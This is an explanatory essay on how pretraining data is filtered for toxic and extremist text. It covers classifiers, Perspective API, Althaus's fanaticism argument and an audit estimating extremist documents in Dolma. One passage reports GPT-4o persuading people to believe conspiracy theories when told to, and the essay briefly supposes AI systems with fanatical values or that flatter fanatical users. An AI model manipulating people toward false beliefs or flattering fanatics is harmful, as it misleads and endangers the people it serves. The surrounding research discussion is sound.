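# Filtering toxic and extremist text from AI training data: what it removes and how it shapes a model's values

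## How text is filtered before a model is trained

Training-data filtering removes text from the collection a language model learns from, before training starts. Developers filter to remove spam and broken pages, save computing time, and exclude material they consider harmful, such as abuse, pornography and the propaganda of violent movements. Programs do nearly all of this work because the collections contain billions of documents, too many for people to read. The practice is disputed because insults and extremist ideas appear on the same pages as history, testimony, slang and political argument, and a model gets both its knowledge and its habits of speech from the text that remains.

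A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model takes in a passage from a large corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the passage. Over trillions of these predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and ways of arguing. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, spent about 47 days on pretraining its largest open model and about 9 days on post-training, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

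Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. If its input is the first lines of a recipe or a pamphlet, it writes the lines that might come next.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that behaves as they choose. They train it on example conversations, reward the answers they prefer, and teach it to refuse some requests. Filters are applied earlier, to the pretraining corpus, so they shape the base model that post-training starts from.

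A few corpora recur in research on filtering. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the source of most of the others. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl cut down to well-formed English. The Pile is an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 hand-picked sources, including books, research papers, computer code and legal texts. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, contains only web pages. Dolma is the Allen Institute's open corpus of three trillion tokens, and Olmo 3 was trained on its third version.

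### One page through the pipeline

As a hypothetical example, a woman posts her grandfather's 900-word account on a local-history site. It describes how he joined a fascist street gang in the 1930s and later left it, quotes three slurs and a marching song, and ends in regret.

The first check looks only at the web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how Falcon's developers combined a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address, weighted by severity. Address checks come first because they take very little computation. The pipeline fully adopts the list compilers' judgment of which sites are bad. The history site is not on any list, so the page passes. If it had been on a free-hosting domain that also carried pornography, it might have been removed before its text was checked.

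Next, a small classifier trained on text whose language is known estimates each page's language, and the pipeline drops pages that are not in a wanted language. This step often removes a very large share of the pages. RefinedWeb's pipeline dropped about half the documents that reached this stage because they were not in English.

The next step applies heuristic rules, which count features such as words and repeated phrases. Engineers can write these rules without examples of good or bad text. Under the rules in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a page fails if it has fewer than 50 words, or if repeated ten-word sequences make up more than half its characters. *Dolma* (2024) includes a rule against documents in which more than half the lines lack closing punctuation. The rules are meant to remove menus, keyword spam and broken pages, but the punctuation rule could also remove a poem.

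Some pipelines also filter pages with a word blocklist. The original C4 pipeline dropped every document containing any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", so it would remove a page whose only listed words are three quoted slurs. The Essential-Web rules use the same list but reject a page only if it has more than ten listed words, so that page would pass. They skip the check for pages that look like mathematics or code.

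A quality classifier scores a page by how closely it resembles reference text, which serves as the example of what to keep. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from a blocklist, which defines what to remove and lets everything else through. Because the classifier gives low scores to pages unlike the reference text, the choice of that text strongly affects what is kept. For GPT-3 it was Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from the forum site Reddit. For Google's PaLM it was Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and for Meta's LLaMA it was pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references.

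The Allen Institute more recently chose quite different examples for Olmo 3. The positive ones came from question-and-answer threads and collections of chatbot conversations, and the negative ones were a sample of ordinary filtered web text. The team sorted pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, and gave the better tiers more weight. In one example from the report, the bottom 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. How an old man's plain recollections rank against tidy explanations can therefore affect how often a model trains on them, as well as whether they are removed.

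A toxicity classifier scores text for insults, threats, profanity or attacks on identity groups. The one used on the web portion of Dolma was trained on comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had published with human labels. The filter removed every sentence that scored above 0.4, about 1% of the data. Filtering by sentence could keep a memoir of a fascist gang but cut the gang's language from it. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a different approach, used for a Portuguese corpus. The developers moved documents that scored above 3 on their own toxicity scale into a separate subset and published it, so that other researchers can inspect the text the model was not trained on.

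Deduplication removes copies. For Olmo 3, exact matching cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and then a search for near-copies cut those to 9.8 billion. If another site had reposted the grandfather's account, only one version would remain.

Developers run the filtering steps in different orders. The Allen Institute removes duplicates before it scores quality. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) first divides web pages into mathematics, code, science and engineering, English, and non-English, then filters each pool by its own rules. It applies no classifier to the mathematics pages. Whatever the order, most of the discarded text is removed for reasons unrelated to harm. Early cleaning and deduplication alone cut Olmo 3's web corpus from roughly 250 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

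### How a classifier turns text into a verdict

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Suppose people have marked thousands of comments as toxic (1) or not toxic (0). A simple classifier counts the words and word pairs in each comment and gives every one of them a weight. It adds up the weights, plus a constant, and squeezes the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

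Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between each comment's score and its human label. A word that appears mostly in comments labeled toxic ends up with a high positive weight. Larger classifiers replace the sum with a neural network, but they are also trained to match human labels.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is −3 and the weights are +4 for "idiot", +0.5 for "you are" and −1 for "recipe". "You are an idiot" then has a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82, while "An idiot-proof recipe" has a sum of 0 and a score of 0.5. The filter deletes a text only if its score *s* is greater than a threshold *t*. A threshold of 0.4 deletes both texts, so the recipe is a false positive. A threshold of 0.7 deletes only the insult. A threshold of 0.9 keeps both, so the filter misses the insult.

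The weights record association rather than meaning. If the training comments that mention gay people are mostly abuse, the word "gay" itself gets a positive weight, which raises a comment's toxicity score. Jigsaw found this in its early tests, where "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Similar errors affect African American Language, the language varieties associated with Black Americans.

### Perspective API

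Jigsaw's Perspective API is the best-documented toxicity classifier, and for years it was the standard one. It is a free web service, launched in 2017, that scores text for toxicity, threat, insult, profanity and other attributes. Newspapers used it to help moderate reader comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 29 papers in which researchers used it to filter training data.

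*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews and public documents to reconstruct how human labellers judged toxicity. Crowdworkers rated comments, some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Their instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

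That "or otherwise" makes the labelling instructions broader than the public definition. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". Hartmann and colleagues point out that under this wording a comment must be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while under the labelling instructions either was enough. The model therefore learned a broader notion of toxicity than the one its users read about. People also often disagree about individual comments. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments.

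Jigsaw's toxicity score is easy to misread. Jigsaw's documentation presents it as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. It doesn't measure severity. In Jigsaw's example, quoted in *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024), "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning eight in ten readers would find it toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a test set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real corpus.

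A high toxicity score is weaker evidence than it looks when toxic text is rare. Suppose a score of 0.9 means the odds are nine to one that a text is toxic, in a collection where half the texts are. If the same classifier is used on a corpus where one text in a hundred is toxic, the odds for a text with that score drop to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, so most texts with that score would be false positives. The real figure depends on the corpus and on how the classifier behaves there.

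Advice on thresholds has been imprecise. Longpre and colleagues report a recommended range of 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's purpose, and they tested thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95. A copy of the documentation on *Google*, an integration page from the software company ModsysML, recommends 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering training data and says that lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked a value such as 0.7 and did not report it.

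Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Filtering the same corpus at the same threshold could therefore give different results in different years. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, which is enough for a reader's comment but only a small part of a web page. Its documentation didn't mention this limit.

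Conversation AI, the research project that produced Perspective, advises against using it for automated moderation because the models make too many errors. Corpus filtering is a harsher use than automated moderation, since a commenter can at least notice that a comment has vanished and complain.

Jigsaw will close its Perspective API after December 31, 2026, and will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its stated reason is that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw's labels will remain in use, because Dolma's classifier and Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, were trained on comments Jigsaw published.

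### Toxic is not the same as extremist

Everyday speech runs several kinds of bad text together, and filters make it costly to do so. Toxic text is rude, insulting or threatening. Hateful text attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. Extremist text promotes an extremist ideology, and since definitions of extremism differ, a count of it means little until someone states which definition applies. Fringe text puts forward a view that very few people hold. Low-quality text is badly written, empty or useless, though to a classifier it is merely text unlike the reference examples. These invented lines come apart as follows:

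| Invented text | Toxic wording | Hateful | Extremist | Fringe | Low quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Only a moron would build that bookcase without the manual." | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "With regret, I conclude that people of that faith cannot be decent neighbours." | No | Yes | Not by itself | No | No |
| "Voting has failed. Those who take up arms against the ministries act justly." | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
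| "The moon landings took place on a film set. The shadows settle it." | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| "shoes cheap shoes buy best shoes online cheap" | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The grandfather's memoir would add an awkward row: toxic words throughout, in a text written against extremism.

None of the usual filtering steps measures extremism. An address blocklist removes an extremist site only if its compilers listed that site, and a word list removes extremist text only if it contains listed words, such as swear words. A calm, correctly spelled essay in favour of political violence can pass every step if it is hosted on an ordinary blog. Studies collected by Hartmann and colleagues found that the toxicity classifier Perspective also missed hate speech that relies on background knowledge, detected antisemitism only at a very basic level, and flagged replies that argued against hate.

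Quality filters don't reliably remove toxic text. Longpre and colleagues scored documents in C4 and the Pile for toxicity and quality, and found that highly toxic documents had higher text quality, on average, than less toxic ones. Books were the most toxic part of the Pile but also contained high-quality text. The villains and quarrels in novels may partly explain this.

### Where the judgement enters

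Even filters that look mechanical depend on human decisions, because someone writes the labelling instructions, picks the reference texts and sets the threshold. A footnote in Dolma's documentation describes the criteria behind so-called quality filters as "inherently ideological". The model learns from the text that remains, so these decisions can affect which views it reproduces and which voices it can imitate.

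The judgement about what to remove is sometimes obvious. For the multilingual model in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the developers sorted Russian-language text into 200 topic clusters and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. Such a filter selects text by topic, regardless of the position it takes, so it can remove a Russian essay against a war along with one in favour of it.

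Outsiders often can't see how developers decide which text is harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of strategy for reducing harmful text. They also found that recent reports tend to describe their filters in generic terms without including the code, and that several don't mention such filtering.

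Training on an unfiltered crawl is also a choice about values, even if the developers don't think of it as one, because the crawl over-represents people who post a lot and text that other sites copy. Two thirds of the Olmo 3 documents that reached deduplication were exact copies. A developer who left them in would give more weight to opinions that were repeated more often.

The evidence therefore needs to show whether removing toxic or extremist text makes a model less likely to express or adopt fanatical views, and whose boundary between acceptable and unacceptable text the filters apply.

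## The arguments for and against removing fanatical text

Some people who study the long-term effects of AI worry that a powerful system could pick up certainty, hatred and ruthlessness from its training text and act on them. That could do more harm than a chatbot repeating an insult. David Althaus and co-authors explain this worry at length in their essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They also consider keeping fanatical books out of pretraining, covering much of the argument on both sides, and decide against it.

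### What makes an ideology fanatical

Althaus and his co-authors looked for what Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism have in common. They settled on three characteristics:

- absolute certainty, about facts and about morals
- "Manichean tribalism", which divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"
- willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

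Each of these comes in degrees, and a person can be high on one and low on another. The most dangerous fanatics are high on all three. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who held Nazi beliefs only as probabilities, could still change his mind. Someone full of hatred who would never use violence does much less damage. Martin Luther King Jr. had radical aims and strong convictions, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence, so he isn't a fanatic under this definition.

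They chose "fanaticism" over "extremism" because "extremism" usually refers to anti-establishment movements at the edge of society, and they also wanted to cover ideologies that have taken control of a state. The choice matters for filtering because a filter that measured distance from mainstream opinion could remove Martin Luther King Jr.'s writing from 1963 but keep the official newspaper of a one-party state.

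### Why an AI system's values might matter so much

The argument is partly historical. By the essay's count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, excluding accidental famines and pandemics. Several of those classifications are debatable, as the essay concedes, and no atrocity has a single cause. Althaus wrote in reply to readers' comments that he would worry about fanaticism even if the historical record were much milder.

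His main reason is that as better technology reduces deaths from disease and hunger, a growing share of the remaining harm is intentional. Superintelligent AI would extend this trend. Whoever directed it could bring about almost any outcome, so the result would depend on what they wanted for its own sake.

Compromise is possible when suffering is only a by-product of what people want. Althaus gives the example of people who love wilderness. They don't want wild animals to suffer, and they might accept a wilderness with less suffering in it. A fanatic who thinks his enemies deserve torment wants the suffering itself, and he regards compromise as betrayal.

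The essay estimates how common such wishes are from its own survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, using only the 1,084 who passed checks for attention and consistency. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of these respondents agreed with creating a hell if none existed, chose "forever" as the length of punishment, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers. Answers to strange hypothetical questions in an online survey are weak evidence of what anyone would do. But the Chinese figure does suggest that scripture isn't the only source of the attitude, since most people in China are atheist or agnostic.

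Time for reflection might not help either. In an earlier sketch, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus points out that fanatical ideologies forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil. A believer might use a very capable AI to make the world fit the belief.

A training filter addresses only one of two dangers. The first is that a human fanatic controls an AI system that does whatever he asks. Its training text hardly matters in this case, because the fanatical values are his. The second, which a filter does address, is that the AI system has fanatical traits of its own. The essay contrasts a universe of misaligned "super-Buddhas" with one of "super-Stalins". Humans have lost control in both, but the second contains far more suffering. Systems that advise people fall somewhere between these two dangers, since they can calm a fanatical user or flatter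 him. A model that has learned to agree with its users could flatter a fanatic even if it was never trained on fanatical text.

### The case against filtering *Mein Kampf*

Althaus and his co-authors think pretraining deeply influences a model's character in ways that are hard to undo with later training. This seems to favour filtering, but they reject the idea of keeping *Mein Kampf* away from models altogether for three reasons: filtering doesn't work well even for narrow topics, it would let developers censor whatever they disagree with, and it would make models worse at understanding how fanatical movements arise and spread. They would rather have a model that knows the horrors of history and has the values to see why the book is wrong. They also suggest adding synthetic text that displays impartiality, compassion and humility to the pretraining data.

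The claim that filtering works poorly now looks too strong. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though they could use the information when it appeared in a prompt. But the study tested only knowledge. A model can lack the recipe for a toxin because the recipe wasn't in its training data, and this may not extend to contempt for an out-group, which a model could learn from a great many ordinary pages.

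Scale is also a problem. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, about the size of Olmo 3's web corpus after deduplication, and one in 100,000 is fanatical. (The rates in this example are invented.) A filter that finds 90% of the fanatical documents removes 90,000 and leaves 10,000. If it also wrongly removes 1% of everything else, it discards about 100 million acceptable documents, more than a thousand for each fanatical one it removes. Developers could discard fewer acceptable documents by using a more careful classifier, but they would still be training on some fanatical text.

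The worry about abuse is reasonable, but it applies equally to the essay's own proposal. A developer who can delete opponents' arguments can also write millions of synthetic pages praising their own. Added text is perhaps easier to check, because a developer can publish it for outsiders to read. But developers can also publish the text they remove, as they did for Tucano's Portuguese corpus.

That leaves the argument from understanding, which depends on how a model's reading affects its behaviour.

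### Protection by absence and protection by recognition

The argument for removing fanatical text rests on the hypothesis that a model that has not read it will not express or adopt fanatical views. The opposing hypothesis is that a model needs to have read such text to identify it, reject it and learn from later training to avoid it.

Both sound plausible, and they make different predictions about three things that researchers can measure.

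If keeping toxic text out of the training data protects a model, a filtered model should produce less toxic text as a base model and keep that advantage after post-training. If learning to recognize toxic text protects it, an unfiltered model may well be worse as a base model but should match or outperform the filtered one after post-training. An experiment that tests only base models therefore can't show which explanation is right.

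**Detection.** If protection by recognition is right, a filtered model will be worse at telling hateful comments from harmless ones, especially when the hatred is coded or polite. Protection by absence is about what a model tends to do, so it implies no firm prediction about detection. Its supporters could accept some loss of detection and use a separate classifier instead.

**Ease of later correction.** A simplified picture of a model's internals shows what is at stake. As a model reads, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. Suppose that toxicity corresponds to one direction in that space of numbers, *w*, and some useful trait, such as frankness about religion, to another direction, *v* (both of length 1). Developers can then reduce toxicity by subtracting some of *w*:

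*h*′ = *h* − α*w*

where α is the strength of the correction. The same step changes the model's frankness by α(*w*·*v*), in which *w*·*v* measures how far the two directions overlap. If they are at right angles, the overlap is zero and the correction does no damage to frankness.

Filtering could change both α and the overlap. A filtered model has less toxicity to subtract, so α can be smaller, which supports protection by absence. But the model has also seen fewer examples from which to learn how toxicity differs from frankness, so the overlap may be larger, which supports protection by recognition. For example, with invented numbers, a filtered model might need α = 1 with an overlap of 0.5, giving a side effect of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while an unfiltered model might need α = 4 with an overlap of 0.1, giving 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Small changes to these numbers would reverse the result, so experiments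 are needed to find out which effect is larger.

Whether to remove fanatical text may also depend on how much of it there is. A little might be enough to teach a model to recognize fanaticism, while a lot might teach it to write that way. The exposure also doesn't have to happen in pretraining. Althaus and his co-authors suggest post-training on paired examples of fanatical and balanced reasoning, so that the model learns to prefer the balanced reasoning. A developer could do this after filtering the pretraining corpus, so that the model sees fanatical text only with a label attached.

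### Does understanding help a model argue back?

The essay's evidence for the value of understanding is an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The participants were 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

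Follow-up work suggests that the conversations worked because of the facts the model presented. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions and found that it lost its persuasive effect when it had to argue without facts and evidence. This supports the essay's view that a well-informed model is better at answering bad ideas.

But a model can use its knowledge to argue for either side. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, argue for or against conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it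 argued for the conspiracies. So the side a model argues for isn't determined by what it knows, and depends in large part on its instructions and later training.

None of these experiments tested filtering, because none compared a model trained on conspiracy literature with one that wasn't. In the 2024 study, the participants supplied the theory and its supporting evidence, and GPT-4 had to supply the facts against the theory. Such facts, for example about why a building collapsed, appear more often in engineering reports than in conspiracy pamphlets.

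I therefore expect a model would lose little of this ability if developers removed the pamphlets and kept the histories, court records and rebuttals.

The argument that training text helps a model understand fanaticism is stronger for text about fanaticism than for text written by fanatics, but a filter that can't distinguish the two removes both.

### Four hard cases, and two more

They are difficult to tell apart, as a few examples show. The table compares a toxicity classifier with two hypothetical filters built on the three-part definition. One filter uses only the words on the page, while the other also takes into account whether the writer endorses them. The verdicts are predictions based on how such filters work, not test results.

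| Text | Toxicity classifier | Three-part filter, words only | Three-part filter, with endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A courteous tract calling for the elimination of a people, with no slurs | Probably keeps | Removes | Removes |
| Scripture describing hell | Could go either way | Could go either way | Keeps, if only God may punish |
| A historian quoting Nazi speeches | May remove the quotations | Removes the quotations | Keeps |
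| A radical but non-violent reformer | Usually keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| A wartime speech against a murderous enemy | Probably keeps | May remove | Depends on the judge's view of the war |
| A calm case for conquest for profit | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

The courteous tract is the best argument for the three-part definition. Its writer is never rude, but he is certain of his views, regards a whole people as evil, and accepts any means of getting rid of them.

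Religious texts are harder to classify. Althaus and his co-authors quote a passage from Thomas Aquinas in which the blessed rejoice at the punishment of the wicked, and a verse of the Quran in which burned skin is replaced so that the punishment can continue. Such passages express certainty and divide humanity into the saved and the damned. But both religions reserve this judgement to God, so the texts don't license believers to use any means. A developer who applied the definition strictly would therefore keep them. A nervous developer might still remove them, because the essay also imagines a future fanatic using AI to build the hell his scripture describes. Removing them would cut texts that matter to more than four billion Christians and Muslims.

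The historian's case depends on whether a text endorses the fanatical views it quotes. A sentence-by-sentence filter like Dolma's could remove the quoted speeches and leave only the commentary, so a model would learn that the speeches were monstrous but not what was in them. The essay itself could be filtered too, because it quotes Hitler praising a "fanatical worldview" and Lenin calling for a war of extermination.

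A reformer's writing is the most likely to pass the filter, but it could still be removed. A toxicity classifier may flag a speech about segregation because it names racial groups, and a labeller who dislikes the reformer's cause may mistake firmness for dogmatism.

One reader of the essay objected that the Mongols committed enormous atrocities without much ideology, simply because they wanted an empire. Althaus and his co-authors answer that pure conquerors are less dangerous in the long run, since they can bargain and have no reason to want eternal suffering. Even so, a filter for fanaticism would not remove dispassionate advice on subjugating other peoples.

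### Can a filter be neutral between political positions?

Supporters of filtering can argue that the three-part definition doesn't take sides, because it concerns how people hold a belief and what they are willing to do for it. It covers fascists, communists and religious fundamentalists, but not people who want to abolish private property or restore a monarchy by persuasion. A developer could publish the criteria, have people of different politics label the examples, and test the classifier by swapping the names of the groups in a text. If "the landlords must be wiped out" and "the peasants must be wiped out" get very different scores, the classifier is biased.

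Courts already apply a rule of this kind. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. It held that a state may punish advocacy of violence, whatever the speaker's ideology, only when the speaker is trying to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

However, an incitement test is too narrow for a training corpus. Whether a speech is likely to cause a riot depends on the crowd listening, and an archived web page has no crowd, so the test would let through much of *Mein Kampf*. Security officials have a similar difficulty with active extremist movements. Participants at an April 2026 meeting stressed that extremist narratives can damage democracy without meeting criminal thresholds, according to *Extremism and national security* (2026) from Wilton Park, a British policy forum.

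Developers who want to catch such material need a broader test, which requires more political judgement. In May 1940, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that Britain was fighting a monstrous tyranny and that its aim was victory at all costs. His wording expresses certainty, portrays the enemy as evil and sets few limits on means. Most readers would keep the speech because they think he was right about the enemy, but that is a judgement about the war that the swap test can't make. Replacing Germany's name with Britain's would make the speech false, so a fair judge might well score the two versions differently.

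The essay's count of fanatics ran into the same difficulty. It excludes a survey result in which about 40 million Americans agreed that patriots "may have to resort to violence" to save the country, because respondents might have been imagining a war. Its worldwide estimate runs from 500 million to a billion people and, by its own account, depends heavily on where one sets the cutoff. The people who wrote the definition couldn't settle what a one-sentence answer meant, and a classifier scoring billions of pages will have to label many equally ambiguous statements without anyone settling what they mean.

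Even so, some filters are more political than others. Published criteria and a swap test would reveal whether a developer had removed one party's manifestos and kept the other's. They would help less in resolving disagreements over which violence is legitimate, which are often the important ones.

### When the dangerous view is the mainstream one

An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology raised a deeper objection in the comments on the essay, arguing that confident worldviews people accept as neutral and rational are also dangerous. The student cited the mass killing of alleged communists in Indonesia in 1965–66, when between 500,000 and a million people died and Western powers encouraged the killers and supplied intelligence in the name of freedom.

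Althaus agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility. But he blamed the killings on fanatical anti-communism, whose adherents saw an existential struggle between good and evil and accepted any means of winning it. In his view, liberal democracies had to hide what they were doing because it violated their own principles, and a free press, courts and elections later helped expose it. Another reader thought this too convenient, since Marxists also excuse communist crimes as departures from true communism. Althaus replied that concentrating power in one party and removing checks on it are core features of Marxism-Leninism, so the horrors that followed were foreseeable. He did accept a warning against complacently assuming that liberals are safe from error.

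His answer works better for judging systems of government than for sorting documents. A filter has only a document's text to work from. That text can't show whether a free press will one day expose a policy, and a dry official cable passing a list of names to an army would contain no hatred. His answer is also awkward for developers. If Cold War anti-communism met all three criteria, an even-handed filter would have to remove some speeches and newspaper columns that were respectable in Washington at the time, along with the pamphlets of guerrillas. A developer who removed only the pamphlets would be filtering texts by how far their writers were from power.

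## Corpus audits: how much extremist text remains

How much extremist text the usual filters leave in a corpus matters because a small amount may affect a model differently from a large amount. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) made the most direct estimate in *Beyond the pale*. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from the Dolma corpus and concluded that about 1 in 2,000 contained extremist narratives or hate speech.

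Dolma's developers had already filtered this text. They deleted sentences that scored as toxic and left out 26,123 Reddit forums that Reddit had banned or that carried adult material. They also tried a stricter toxicity threshold, 0.0004 instead of 0.4, which removed about a third of the text. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests, but the developers kept the looser threshold because they needed enough text, according to *Dolma*.

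### How the audit worked

Four language models read the documents and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each one met a definition of extremism. The prompt told them to judge only the text and to ignore its source and author. Nikolaev and Mattheis tried three definitions, lightly adapted:

- **UK government:** promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance in order to destroy other people's fundamental rights, overturn liberal democracy, or deliberately make it easier for others to do either.
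- **J.M. Berger**, from his book *Extremism*: believing that one's own group can't succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Hostile action runs from verbal attacks to genocide.
- **Alex Schmid**, from a handbook of terrorism research: political expression that the moderate mainstream doesn't accept, typically by groups that are antidemocratic, intolerant, fanatical and willing to use any means.

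Schmid's list of traits is close to the three-part definition of fanaticism that Althaus and his co-authors use. But his list also measures distance from the mainstream, which they wanted to avoid doing.

The models also answered a combined prompt on whether a document met any of the three definitions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then used the same prompt to recheck every flagged document. The table shows how many documents each model flagged and, in brackets, how many of those GPT-4o mini accepted.

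| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK | Any of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

A document that meets Berger's definition meets at least one of the three definitions, so the last column should never be smaller than the others. Llama failed this check, and Nikolaev and Mattheis judged it unreliable. Gemma 4 wasn't fully consistent either. It flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition alone, but answered "no" for 69 of them when the prompt included the other two definitions as well.

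The first counts range from 195 to 1,356, a factor of seven, but after the second check they differ by less than a factor of two. Some of that agreement is artificial, because a single model applied the same combined test to every document, whichever definition it had first matched.

### What the expert found

Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had accepted, ten for each definition. Mattheis read them three times on different days and sorted them as follows.

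| Verdict | UK | Berger | Schmid | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| News about extremism or terrorism | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Violent or very partisan, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear without local context | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Presents extreme ideas as normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

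Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing and one was left-wing. Two of the right-wing texts openly called for violence.

One of the news articles reported that Afghan clerics wanted a Christian convert put on trial, and it quoted their threats. Two language models in a row wrongly classified it as extremist speech. A filter would make the same mistake with a historian who quotes Nazi speeches.

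Some of the expert's verdicts are also debatable. One text Mattheis classed as right-wing extremist was an article promoting a book that argued majority rule had ruined South Africa. The text classed as harmless was a comment predicting a bloody revolution and saying that Americans would happily make billionaires extinct. The paper describes this comment as pushback against extremism and polarisation. Nobody else coded the texts, so we don't know how often two experts would disagree.

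### From 30 texts to 1 in 2,000

Sixteen of the 30 texts were extremist or hateful, slightly more than half. About 200 of Gemma 4's documents had survived the second check, so the same share gives an estimate of about 100 extremist or hateful documents in the sample of 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. If hate speech is excluded and only the ten extremist texts count, the estimate falls to about 70 documents, or 1 in 2,800.

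Nikolaev and Mattheis put Dolma at roughly 5 billion documents, excluding computer code. If 1 in 2,000 were harmful, that would be 2.5 million documents. Allowing for a possible tenfold overcount, they speak of hundreds of thousands. Dolma's documentation gives about 4.2 billion documents without code for version 1.6. That would make 2.1 million harmful documents, or 210,000 after the same allowance, which is still in the hundreds of thousands.

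They call this a lower bound because nobody read the more than 199,000 documents that Gemma 4 had passed over. Mattheis could only identify documents that the models had wrongly flagged, not harmful ones they had missed. A spot check would have revealed little. If Gemma 4 had missed 100 harmful documents, a random sample of 1,000 rejected ones would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. Gemma 4 may well have missed some, since GPT-4o mini accepted 274 of the documents Qwen 2.5 flagged and only 217 of those Gemma 4 flagged.

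It is a lower bound only for someone who accepts Mattheis's verdicts, though. A stricter reader would bring the estimate down.

How much can 30 readings support? The usual 95% margin of error for 16 out of 30 is

0.53 ± 1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 30) = 0.53 ± 0.18

so the true share of harmful texts among those Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini agreed on could be anywhere from 35% to 71%. Applied to the 217 documents from the combined prompt, that gives between 75 and 155. The choice of what to count matters about as much as chance. Counting only extremist texts gives 72, while counting everything except the news articles and the harmless comment gives 181. The luck of the original draw adds less, since a count near 100 would typically vary by about 20 either way.

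None of these uncertainties comes close to a factor of ten, so it is fairly safe to say that Dolma contains at least hundreds of thousands of such documents, even though the estimate rests on so few readings. It would not be safe to make any finer claim, such as one about the proportion of left-wing to right-wing texts.

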